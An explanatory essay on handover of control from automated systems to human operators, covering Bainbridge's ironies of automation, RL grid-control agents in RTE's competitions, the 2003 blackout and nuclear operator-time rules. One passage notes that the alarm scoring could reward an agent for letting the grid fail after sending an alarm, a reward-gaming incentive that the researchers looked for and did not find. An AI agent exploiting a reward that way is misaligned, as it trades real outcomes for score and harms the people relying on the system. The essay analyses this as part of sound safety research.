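# How autonomous cyber-physical systems hand control to a human operator when they find no safe countermeasure

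## What a handover to a human operator is, and why it is difficult

A cyber-physical system is a physical process or machine that computers control through sensors and actuators. Examples include cars with automated driving, airliners on autopilot, power grids, water works and nuclear plants. Many of these systems include a runtime monitor, a component that checks the running system for failures, intrusions or unsafe behaviour. When the monitor detects a problem, the system can often respond by itself with a countermeasure, such as braking, switching to a backup sensor or cutting a suspicious device off from its network. Sometimes, though, the system finds no countermeasure that it can predict to be safe. It can then transfer control to a person. This transfer is called a handover, and the signal that requests it is called a takeover request.

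An autonomous system can hand control to a human operator as a last resort, since a person may improvise where a fixed program cannot. The handover is difficult because the operator takes over when the process is at its worst, often after hours of little involvement. Psychologists have studied this problem for more than forty years.

### How a system runs out of safe countermeasures

Furrer (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes runtime protection as a cycle of three steps: monitor, analyse and intervene. He assumes that no development process removes every flaw from a complex system, so hidden vulnerabilities remain when the system enters service. An extra layer of hardware and software, which he calls a protective shell, has to catch their consequences while the system runs.

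The monitoring step uses two kinds of detector together. A static detector compares sensor readings, actuator values and internal variables such as speed with written references, such as specifications or permitted ranges. A dynamic detector applies machine learning to data streams such as video and radar. In the analysis step, a model that has learned normal behaviour from real or simulated data classifies incoming data as normal, an outlier or an anomaly. An outlier is rare but possible, while an anomaly should not occur, and only an anomaly triggers an intervention. The intervention algorithm can then block or override a control function, replace a sensor or actuator value, or change the system's surroundings, for instance by turning the traffic lights red around a crash. Furrer regards intervention as the riskiest step, because a wrong decision directly affects the physical world.

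One of his examples concerns intruders on MIL-STD-1553, a data bus standard from 1973 that still serves in aircraft such as the F-35. Messages on this bus follow a strict timetable, so irregular traffic stands out. The detector uses a cumulative sum, which in its usual form is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

where x(t) is the measured feature (say, the gap between two messages), μ is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. If an intruder shifts the feature upward by a steady amount δ, larger than k, the alarm comes after roughly h/(δ − k) messages. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a later warning, and whatever delay the designer accepts here comes out of the time left for everything that follows.

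After the alarm, the shell might isolate the suspicious device, which is safe if the aircraft can fly without it. If the flight controls depend on the device's data, isolating it could do more damage than the attack.

The journal version of Furrer's paper, *Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026), divides intervention into a planning module, which searches for a response, and an execution module, which carries it out. Engineers must define and build the possible interventions during development, it adds. This largely explains why a search can fail, because the list of countermeasures comes from the same design process that overlooked the flaw. Neither version treats handover as a fallback. Both give the same nine examples of interventions, and the only one that involves contacting a person is a call to a cardholder about an unusual payment. In the ship example, control moves in the opposite direction,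 with software overriding the mariners when it computes a collision course.

A search may come up empty for quite different reasons, and the reason largely determines whether a person could do any better.

- The fault may be unknown. An anomaly detector registers that behaviour has departed from normal, which is much less than a diagnosis, and most countermeasures suit a particular cause. Here the case for a handover is strongest, because a person who understands the process may work out the cause.
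- The sensors may be untrustworthy. A planner predicts the result of each option from current readings, and if an intruder may have falsified those readings, none of the predictions holds. A person helps only with an independent view, such as a window or a telephone line to a colleague standing beside the pump.
- Every option may lead to predicted harm, as when a car has an obstacle ahead and traffic on both sides. A driver who takes over inherits the same bad choices. An operator in a plant might have one that is not on the machine's list, such as closing a valve by hand.
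- The computer may have no time to evaluate its options. A person will then hardly ever have time either.

### Four responses when nothing is safe

The system can keep operating in a degraded mode, with reduced speed or function. Furrer's example is a car that limits itself to 80 km/h after its antiskid control fails. Degraded operation assumes that the monitor has located the fault and that the remaining functions are sound. A speed limit compensates for missing antiskid control but is poor protection against an intruder who can command the steering.

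The system can also go to a safe state, a condition it can hold without further control, like a train after an emergency stop. This is possible only if such a state exists and the system can reach it with whatever still works. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutdown is simple and cheap. Her example of a process that can't be shut down this way was an aircraft in the air, which a person or a machine has to stabilise.

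A third possibility is for the system to take the least bad action, accepting some harm to avoid more. For instance, it might brake hard and risk a collision from behind. To do this, it needs predictions good enough to rank the harms, and somebody must have decided beforehand that the machine may make such a choice. Furrer considers the lack of binding laws and liability rules the biggest obstacle to any automatic intervention, and a deliberately harmful one is surely the hardest kind to authorise.

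The remaining response is to hand over, which presupposes an operator who is present, informed and able to act in time.

Furrer counts degraded modes and safe states among the ordinary interventions, so a planner will normally have evaluated them before it concludes that no safe countermeasure exists. They are then available in weaker forms, such as a stop in a live traffic lane or a reduced speed that may not be low enough. Designers can also combine these measures with a handover. Slowing the vehicle while requesting a takeover gives the driver more time and makes a late or clumsy takeover less dangerous.

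### The condition a handover must meet

Two lengths of time decide whether a handover can work at all. The time available runs from the takeover request, or from the first usable warning if that comes sooner, until nobody can prevent the harm any longer. The time needed is what the person takes to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act effectively. A handover can help only if

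time available > t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act)

The deadline for acting comes before the accident. A large ship that needs several minutes to turn passes its deadline several minutes before the collision, when the sea ahead may still look open. The time the operator has depends just as much on when the system gives its warning. A system that works through all its countermeasures first uses up part of that time. It could warn the operator while it is still searching, but some of those warnings would turn out to be unnecessary.

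Each term on the right-hand side covers a different activity. Noticing ends when the operator's attention is on the problem, and an alarm can speed it up. Understanding means forming a correct enough picture of the fault and the process around it. Deciding may be quick if the operator has practised a response that fits the situation, and slow if they have to invent one. Acting includes getting to the controls, operating them and checking that the process responds. All four vary between people and between occasions, so comparing the average time needed with the average time available is misleading. If the median operator needs exactly the time available, half of all takeovers come too late. Designers therefore have to plan for slow operators. Nuclear engineers calculate the margin between the time available and the time needed, and driving researchers measure takeover times in simulators.

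As a rough guide, Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the process can safely run without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the process. For failures between these extremes, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking, which takes frequent sessions on a realistic simulator. If an emergency requires more separate actions than a person can make in the time available, she proposed that the machine make some of them and a highly practised operator make the rest.

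Even with enough time, the operator needs accurate information and working controls. An intrusion can take away both, since an attacker who reaches the control computers may also be able to falsify the displays. When the operator can no longer see the true state of the process, engineers call it loss of view. The operator must also be able to do something the machine cannot, such as diagnose an unfamiliar fault, use information the sensors lack or reach equipment outside the computer's control. Without such an advantage, a handover does little to prevent an accident.

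### Why automation makes the takeover harder

Bainbridge's paper mainly concerns the process industries, with examples from the flight deck. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. She first argues that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. Nobody selected these tasks because people are good at them, and operators often get little support in doing them.

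Taking over when something goes wrong is one of the tasks that automation leaves to the human operator. A faulty process needs unusual actions, so the person who takes over should be more skilled and less busy than the average operator.

Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a beginner again, especially at judging when and how strongly to act. Such an operator can set the process swinging and then has to work out whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings.

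Knowledge of the process fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. They learn how a plant works by trying things and seeing the results. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute because, without practical exercises, trainees have no framework for understanding what they are taught. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

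The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. An operator in control has already formed predictions and half-made decisions about what the plant will do next, and this takes time. On manually run plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic controller has no such period and must act on minimal information.

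Bainbridge thought that an operator could not stay prepared by watching closely. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, the computer is used because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, so nobody can check its decisions in real time.

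Automatic control can also hide a growing fault from the operator, because the controller compensates for it and keeps the readings near normal until it can correct no further. In 1985, a China Airlines jumbo jet lost power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot held the left wing down to counteract the uneven thrust. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right and fell into a steep dive. The crew regained control, but the aircraft was extensively damaged.

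Bainbridge concluded that, paradoxically, automation gives the operator "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control". The operators of one automated plant seem to have felt this themselves, as they switched the process to manual on night shifts when no managers were present.

The paper reports no experiment of its own, and some of its premises are better supported than others. Studies support its claims about vigilance and beginners' control errors, but its remark about the next generation of operators was a forecast. The argument also does not show that automation makes a system less safe overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manual plant has 100 disturbances a year and its operators mishandle 5 per cent of them, causing five failures. If automation handles 90 of the disturbances but leaves the operators so out of practice that they mishandle 30 per cent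 of the other ten, failures still fall to three a year. The argument is, however, a reason not to use the old 5 per cent rate in a safety calculation for the automated plant. In this example, doing so would give an estimate of one failure every two years, when the true rate is six times as high.

Her remedies were mostly forms of practice. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on simulators where that is not possible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies more than fixed responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. She wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of 'human factors'*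 (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea from automation to training, procedures and design, the other standard remedies of human factors engineering. Each of these can also enlarge the problem it is meant to solve.

### Situation awareness and being out of the loop

Bainbridge's operator lacks what later researchers called situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a water works operator with situation awareness sees that the level in a tank is falling, recognises that the inlet valve has closed, and expects the pump to run dry in ten minutes. An operator who has only been supervising, and has lost this awareness or the matching manual skill, is called out of the loop. An alarm can make that operator look at the screen within a second or two, but understanding the situation again takes longer.

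Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied one part of the problem, which is that people fail to notice when automation misses something. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching missed malfunctions than those with the alternating rate.

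When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whichever kind of automation they had. This is only weak evidence against Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for rare events, because malfunctions were frequent enough to calculate the automation's detection rate in each ten-minute block, whereas an operator in a real plant may wait months for one. The experiment suggests more specifically that people with several tasks stop checking the one that seems to need no attention. Designers cannot use this result by making automation fail more often on purpose, because operators would then stop trusting it, as Bainbridge had already warned.

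The effects of automation also depend on which part of the job the machine takes over. For *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber tested thirty people on a simulated control task divided into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Automating implementation helped most while everything worked, but people recovered worse from failures when implementation had been automated. Automating selection hardly improved performance, but it went with lower workload and higher situation awareness, so giving up a task does not always reduce awareness. The finding about implementation is a concern for systems that rely on handover, because most automation takes over the control actions first.

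Endsley's later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), calls the general pattern an automation conundrum. As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators' situation awareness falls and they are less likely to be able to take over. Engineers who make failures rarer should therefore expect the remaining handovers to go worse, and should retest them after each improvement.

Automation bias, a related difficulty, is the tendency to favour an automatic system's suggestions over contradictory information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. It can persist after the operator has started to pay attention. It leads people to miss problems the system did not report (errors of omission) and to follow wrong instructions (errors of commission). Both matter for takeover requests. A request that includes a diagnosis saves the operator time in understanding the problem,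 but if the diagnosis is wrong, because of a fault or because an intruder has tampered with the data, the operator may act on it despite contrary evidence from other instruments. According to Bainbridge, operators who follow even good advice react more slowly than those who work out the sequence of actions themselves. A request without a diagnosis avoids these effects, but the operator must then find the fault in the limited time available.

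## A power-grid agent that must warn its operator before it fails

A system that can predict its own failure can warn the operator early, but some of its alarms will be unnecessary. In 2021 RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, built this trade-off into a programming competition. Participants wrote agents that ran a simulated power grid for a week at a time. An agent earned points for avoiding blackouts and, if one occurred, for having alerted a human operator in good time.

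The competition belongs to a series called Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN, which RTE launched in 2019. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that wind and solar power make grid flows harder to predict, and that RTE wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could help its operators. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The winning agents improved from round to round but still failed to keep the grid running in some scenarios. Marot concluded in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (2022) that operators would not trust such an agent to work alone. He and his colleagues at RTE aimed instead for an assistant that warns the operator when it is in trouble and gives back control.

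### The simulated grid and its blackouts

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the task and its results. The grid has 36 substations and makes up about a third of a standard test network. Each time step is five minutes, because human operators work with snapshots of the grid at that interval. Each of the 24 test scenarios lasts a week, or 2,016 steps. At every step the agent receives the complete state of the grid, and it can try an action in a simulator before taking it. It does not know about outages in advance, and future demand and generation are uncertain.

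Electricity spreads over a grid's lines according to the laws of physics, and nobody can direct it from a particular power station to a particular customer. When one line drops out, its power shifts to the others and may overload them. An agent can relieve an overload cheaply by switching lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation, and it has more than 70,000 such actions to choose from. It can also change the output of power plants, which costs more. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, which may overload other lines and lead to a cascade.

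A program called the opponent disconnects power lines at random to simulate equipment faults and deliberate attacks. About once a day, it disconnects one of ten lines for two to eight hours, favouring the heavily loaded ones. The scenario ends in a blackout as soon as any substation loses some of its consumption. This definition of a blackout is strict, since a real operator might regard the same event as a local power cut.

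### What an alarm costs and when it counts

An agent that expects to fail can raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid. An agent that raised one at every step would never miss a blackout, and no operator could work with it. Marot and colleagues therefore gave the operator a limited budget of attention, α, which changes at each step as follows:

- with an alarm, α(t+1) = α(t) − 1
- without an alarm, α(t+1) = α(t) + 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

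A day has 288 steps, so the budget regrows by 1.5 units a day. An agent with a full budget can send three alarms in quick succession. It then has to wait 16 hours before it can send another, or two days for the budget to refill completely.

The ideal alarm comes 35 minutes before the blackout, which should give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. Alarms count only if they come 10 to 60 minutes ahead, because later ones leave no time for study and earlier ones are too unspecific. The organisers chose these numbers without measuring them on operators, and they note that future competitions may change the 35 minutes. Still, 35 minutes is close to the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's plant operators spent getting a feel for the process before a shift.

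If the grid survives the week, the agent gets an alarm score of 100. If the grid fails without a valid alarm, the score is −200. If the grid fails after a valid alarm, the score depends on the timing and the area. Marot and colleagues print a formula in which the points fall in proportion to the timing error, and Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) repeat it in the journal version of the paper. However, the scores in their results table do not fit that formula. They fit one with a squared error:

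score = 100 × (1 − ((L − 35)/25)²) × F

L is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. F is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 2/3 if it does not.

Suppose an agent raises an alarm 40 minutes before a blackout and names the wrong area. The timing error is 5 minutes, and (5/25)² is 0.04, so the score is 100 × 0.96 × 2/3 = 64. The printed formula would give 100 × (1 − 5/25) × 0.67, or about 54. Two such alarms appear in the results, and both scored 64.

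All nine valid alarms in the results match the squared version. Grid2Op, the open-source simulator behind the competition, also contains a squared term, in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, but that code is a general-purpose reward for agents and halves the score for a wrong area instead of taking off a third. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores*, which computes the competition score, calls a separate component for the alarms. The published scores are therefore the better guide to the rule the organisers applied, which squared the timing error and multiplied the score by two thirds for a wrong area. This rule is more lenient than the printed formula. An alarm for the right area 20 minutes ahead earns 64 points instead of 40.

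The alarm score makes up 30 per cent of the total score, and the cost of running the grid, including blackouts, makes up the rest. An agent gets the same alarm score for a perfect alarm before a blackout as for avoiding a blackout, so once it has sent an alarm, it might gain by letting the grid fail at the predicted time. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the scenarios that the two best agents failed and found none.

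### How well the best agents predicted their failures

The competition attracted 100 participants. The winning agent, xd_silly, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. xd_silly gave valid warning of five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina gave valid warning of four of its eight. The table shows how long before each blackout the agent's best alarm came, and what it scored.

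| Scenario | xd_silly: minutes ahead | Score | SupremaciaChina: minutes ahead | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dec12_1 | 10 | −200 | 10 | −200 |
| dec12_2 | 45 | 56 | 40 | 64 |
| feb40_1 | 10 | −200 | 15 | 24 |
| jan28_1 | 20 | 42.7 | 75 | −200 |
| jan28_2 | 35 | 66.7 | 45 | 56 |
| jun01_1 | 35 | 100 | no blackout | – |
| mar07_1 | no blackout | – | 10 | −200 |
| nov34_1 | 40 | 64 | 10 | −200 |
| nov34_2 | 10 | −200 | 20 | 42.7 |

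Six of the seven failed warnings came exactly ten minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. This may be because a line disconnects after about 15 minutes of overload, so an agent that raises the alarm only once it finds an overload it cannot fix will often have about ten minutes left. Marot and colleagues report that the late alarms often followed the loss of a high-voltage line. The success rate depends heavily on how much time the operator is assumed to need. If ten minutes were enough for a person to act, xd_silly would have given usable warning of all eight blackouts and SupremaciaChina of seven.

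Only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for the area, and four of the nine were well timed partly by luck. Those four came in the scenarios dec12_2 and jan28_2, where both agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm later if they could have.

The agents also sent many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. xd_silly sent 0.63 alarms a day and SupremaciaChina 0.78. Each agent kept its grid running for a little over 130 simulated days in total, which implies roughly 80 alarms from xd_silly and 105 from SupremaciaChina. Each agent had eight blackouts. Some of the alarms may have marked real emergencies that the agent then resolved, but an operator would still have had to respond to them.

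The agents decide when to raise an alarm in different ways. The winner uses a neural network to estimate how each action would change the load on the lines. It searches for sequences of up to four actions and simulates the most promising ones. It raises an alarm only if no sequence relieves the overload, which is very nearly the same as finding no safe countermeasure. SupremaciaChina picks the best action for the current step without planning ahead. It decides when to raise an alarm using rules about overloads and missing lines, and a learned model that estimates whether an alarm is appropriate.

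Scenario jan28_1 shows the effect of this difference. SupremaciaChina used up its budget with an alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, and lost the grid on the third day. The winner got through the same crisis with four actions. It failed only 90 minutes before the end of the week and had enough budget left to send a valid alarm.

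No human operator took part in the competition. An alarm only reduced a budget in the simulation, and the agent stayed in control until the week ended or the grid failed. The results therefore measure how well an agent can warn, not whether a person could have saved the grid after the warning. The budget is also a simple model of a person. Marot and colleagues write that an operator's relationship with the agent improves after a relevant warning and suffers badly after a failure without one, but in the simulation every alarm uses one unit of the budget whether it is right or wrong. A real operator who has answered dozens of alarms without a blackout may well be slower to answer the next.

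### Why simple alarm rules suit a passive agent better

In a separate experiment, Marot and colleagues combined simple alarm rules with two agents of very different ability. The passive agent took no action, while the capable agent simulated many corrective actions and carried out the best one. Both ran on the same 24 month-long scenarios. Neither agent completed any of them, so every scenario contained a blackout to predict.

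Under the basic rule, the agent raised an alarm when a line was out of service and the grid had an overload. The passive agent gave valid warning of 14 of its 24 blackouts, and the capable agent gave valid warning of 10. The researchers then extended the rule so that the agent also simulated the loss of each line the opponent might cut, and raised an alarm if it predicted a severe overload and had not sent an alarm recently. The passive agent's valid warnings rose to 21 and the capable agent's to 13.

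With a passive agent, an overload on a weakened grid almost always leads to a blackout because nothing corrects it. The capable agent often corrects the overload, but the rule does not account for this, so it raises alarms for problems the agent goes on to solve, which use up the budget. The remaining blackouts are also harder to predict because the agent has already handled the simple cases. Some follow an outage so quickly that any alarm raised in response comes too late.

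A useful warning therefore has to predict how the grid and the controller will behave together. Improving the controller changes which situations lead to failure, so warning rules that worked before may stop working. Endsley's automation conundrum is that people's awareness falls as automation becomes more reliable, and this experiment suggests a similar problem in the software meant to alert them. The evidence is limited to two agents and two rules. Marot and colleagues suggest that a learned alarm model might do better. The winner's method might also help, because it bases the alarm on the agent's own search for a solution.

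### Weighing false alarms against missed ones

The 2021 alarm required the agent to predict a blackout within the hour, but many blackouts depended on a random outage that the agent could not foresee. For the 2023 competition, RTE introduced a conditional warning called an alert. An agent raises an alert for a line if it expects that it could not cope with losing that line within the next hour, but it does not have to predict whether the line will fail.

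Many grid operators already follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay secure after the loss of any single component. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* relates the simulated line cuts to this rule. A set of alerts is in effect a list of the lines whose loss the agent expects would leave the grid insecure. The operator can then strengthen these weak points before an outage, instead of starting to respond only after one. An example agent published by RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line that the opponent can attack and raises alerts for the worst cases.

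The default reward for training agents, in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, sets an explicit penalty for each kind of mistake. It applies when the opponent cuts a line and depends on whether the grid survives the following hour.

| | Grid survives | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent before the attack | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

Let p be the probability that losing the line would cause a blackout. Sending an alert has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Staying silent has an expected reward of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. The alert is the better choice when

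3p − 1 > 1 − 11p, which means p > 1/7

An agent trained on this reward should therefore send an alert once it estimates the risk at more than about 14 per cent. A false alert scores 2 points less than correct silence, and a missed blackout scores 12 points less than a correct alert, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 12) = 1/7. For lines right at this threshold, six out of seven alerts will be unnecessary. If a designer increases the penalty for missed blackouts, the threshold falls and the operator receives more false alerts.

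Under the 2021 budget, the effect of raising an alarm depends on how much of the budget is left. When the budget is full, an alarm sacrifices little, because the budget could not grow any further. When only one unit is left, an alarm leaves the agent unable to warn for 16 hours, and outages occur about once a day. The budget therefore rewards agents that save alarms for serious cases, much as a person's limited patience would. The 2023 reward is easier to reason about, but it omits part of the operator's burden because it does not penalize alerts about lines that the opponent never attacks.

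The 2023 competition used the full test network, with 118 substations and 186 lines. RTE (2023) based 25 per cent of the total score on the quality of the alerts, 60 per cent on operation and 15 per cent on the use of renewable energy. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, a company that took part, reports that the Artelys agent came first with 64.96 points and a rival scored 64.11. The rival did better on operation and renewables, but Artelys scored 61.13 for its alerts against 48.97, which decided the order. Van der Sar and colleagues place Artelys second, so the ranking is uncertain. The scores came from simulation, and Artelys considers the interface between agent and operator probably the most important problem to solve before operators can use such agents.

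### Predicting a handover by planning ahead

In *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general method for predicting handovers, using a self-driving car as the example. A planning program works with a simplified model of the world, including features such as the car's position and speed and actions such as changing lanes. It simulates where the car's current decisions lead and looks for situations that the car cannot reliably handle by itself. If it finds one, it searches for a course of action that avoids it. The car asks the driver to take over only if this search fails, and the request comes earlier than a system without planning could send it.

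A second component rates how critical each predicted situation is. It applies formal rules about dangerous traffic situations to the sequence of predicted states and bases its rating on the number and severity of the dangers it finds. Because the rules use concepts close to human reasoning, the system can also briefly explain the result, such as why the driver must take over.

The winning grid agent also searches ahead for a solution and warns the operator if it finds none, but it searches only four steps, or 20 minutes, ahead and does not explicitly allow for uncertainty. The ideal warning time is 35 minutes. A longer search would give earlier warnings, but its predictions would be less certain and more of the warnings would be false. Planning also depends on a correct model. A planner can predict the effects of a construction site or the loss of a known line, but not a fault that its model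 leaves out.

Wiehr and colleagues planned to test the idea in a driving simulator. Each driver would experience four kinds of handover and then rank them: a warning tone alone, the tone after an early request, the tone followed by an explanation, and all three together. The paper proposes a way to give drivers more time but reports no results, so it doesn't show whether they use that time well.

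### Tools that leave the operator in charge

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with major grid operators on *RL2Grid*, a standard set of increasingly complex tasks for autonomous grid agents. The tasks are built on RTE's simulator and are meant to bring the agents' learning methods closer to maturity. The tools that have reached control rooms have a more cautious design, in which the software proposes actions and the operator decides.

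*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision aid that a transmission operator has deployed in its control room. It offers a range of possible actions and shows evidence for and against each. When a tool makes a single recommendation, the operator can only accept or reject it, which encourages some people to accept too readily and others to dismiss good advice. Comparing options is meant to reduce both errors and draw on the operator's expertise. Artelys and TenneT, another grid operator, are developing a related tool that computes plans for the grid's layout a day ahead, when people still have hours to examine them.

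Operators using tools like these don't have to take over suddenly, because they have been making the decisions all along. This should help with the loss of skill and awareness that Bainbridge described, although an operator who habitually picks the top option may still lose some of both. However, the operator's workload stays high, and every action has to wait for a person. Such a tool suits congestion that develops over tens of minutes but is of little use against a cascade that has already started.

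### The 2003 blackout: when the alarms fail silently

All of these designs assume that any warning the software sends will reach the operator. On 14 August 2003, this assumption failed at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force reconstructed the events in its 2004 final report.

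Shortly after 2:14 p.m., the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working without notifying the operators, who took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. When a neighbouring utility telephoned about a brief outage on a shared line, they had no alarm to match the report. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major lines failed one after another when they sagged into overgrown trees. After another important line disconnected at 4:06, no one could control the cascade.

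The first of the three failures came an hour before the cascade began, and an hour was also the longest lead time at which an alarm counted in RTE's competition. The task force concluded that the operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed at 4:06. They had the authority to do so but did not understand the danger in time.

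In the competition, an agent that failed without warning lost 200 points. When no alarms sound in a control room, nobody can tell at the time whether the grid is healthy, the software has missed a problem or the alarms have stopped working. One protection is an independent check that tests the alarm system every few seconds and alerts the operators if it gets no response. The result has to reach the people who depend on the alarms. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages that afternoon when the alarm system's servers failed, but after restarting them, they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

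## Nuclear plants: how long the operator is given to act

RTE's organisers chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning time without measuring operators. Nuclear regulators chose 30 minutes in much the same way, but they apply it to plant design. After a serious fault, a new reactor should be able to protect itself for about half an hour before anyone in the control room has to act.

### Automatic protection first, operators later

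When sensors detect a serious fault, an automatic protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and still roughly 1 per cent several hours later, or tens of megawatts in a large reactor. A shut-down reactor is therefore safe only while something cools it, so the protection system also starts the emergency cooling.

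The operators later work out what has failed, switch pumps to new water supplies when the first tanks run low, and bring the plant to a condition it can hold long term. Engineers set out this division of labour in a safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. If the argument relies on an operator's action, engineers say it "takes credit for" that action.

ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, explains when a safety case may rely on operators to act. Safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, and then work for about 30 minutes without operator help. Equipment must be sized for this, so a cooling tank, for example, has to hold enough water to last until the operators are ready to refill it or switch to another.

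Operators may still act sooner if they see a reason to. They can start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or repair one that has failed to start. But they should not be able to turn off or turn down a system that is working correctly while the protection signal is still active.

### Where the 30-minute rule applies

The 30-minute rule assumes that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The fixed period stops designers from relying on a quick human response. ONR states that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Any such estimate would depend on the fault and the plant.

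In a British safety case, the period starts when the control room receives the indication that a safety system is needed. The earliest moment at which the analysis may assume that operators start to act is

t(start) = max(30 minutes, t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide))

The analysis assumes that operators do not act before minute 30, even if they would be ready sooner. For a crew that would be ready after 12 minutes, the other 18 minutes are margin. If the crew needs 40 minutes, the analysis assumes that they act from minute 40. In either case, the operators must finish the action while the safety system can still prevent harm. For work elsewhere in the plant, the time for instructions, walking and the task itself is added to the 30 minutes.

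How strictly the rule applies varies by country. In Britain it is a strong expectation for new plants, while older plants may rely on earlier operator action if their owners can show why automation is not reasonably practicable. WENRA, the association of Western European regulators, requires owners of existing reactors to justify any operator action within 30 minutes and to support it with procedures that crews practise on a full simulator. WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the start of the fault instead of the first indication, so the crew has less time if the alarm comes late. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant as examples of what an analysis might assume.

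All of this applies to accidents that the plant's designers planned for. For the rarer severe accidents, analysts use their best estimate of when people would act. ONR also accepts times shorter than half an hour for simple tasks, such as when a crane driver is already at the controls and can make any fault safe by stopping the crane.

The United States has no general 30-minute rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began considering a time limit in 1978, according to its *Item B-17*. In 1982, the staff assumed that a trained operator under high stress fails about once in 100 demands, an unstressed operator once in 1,000 and an automatic control once in 10,000. From these figures, they estimated that automating more actions would reduce the risk, at a cost of about $72 million across 143 plants. They warned that their comparison of benefit and cost could be wrong by a factor of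 10 to 100. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, judging that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

American engineers have instead used an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, whose minimum times depend on how rare the event is. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives the values from the 1994 edition, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch or closing a valve.

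| Expected frequency per reactor-year | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

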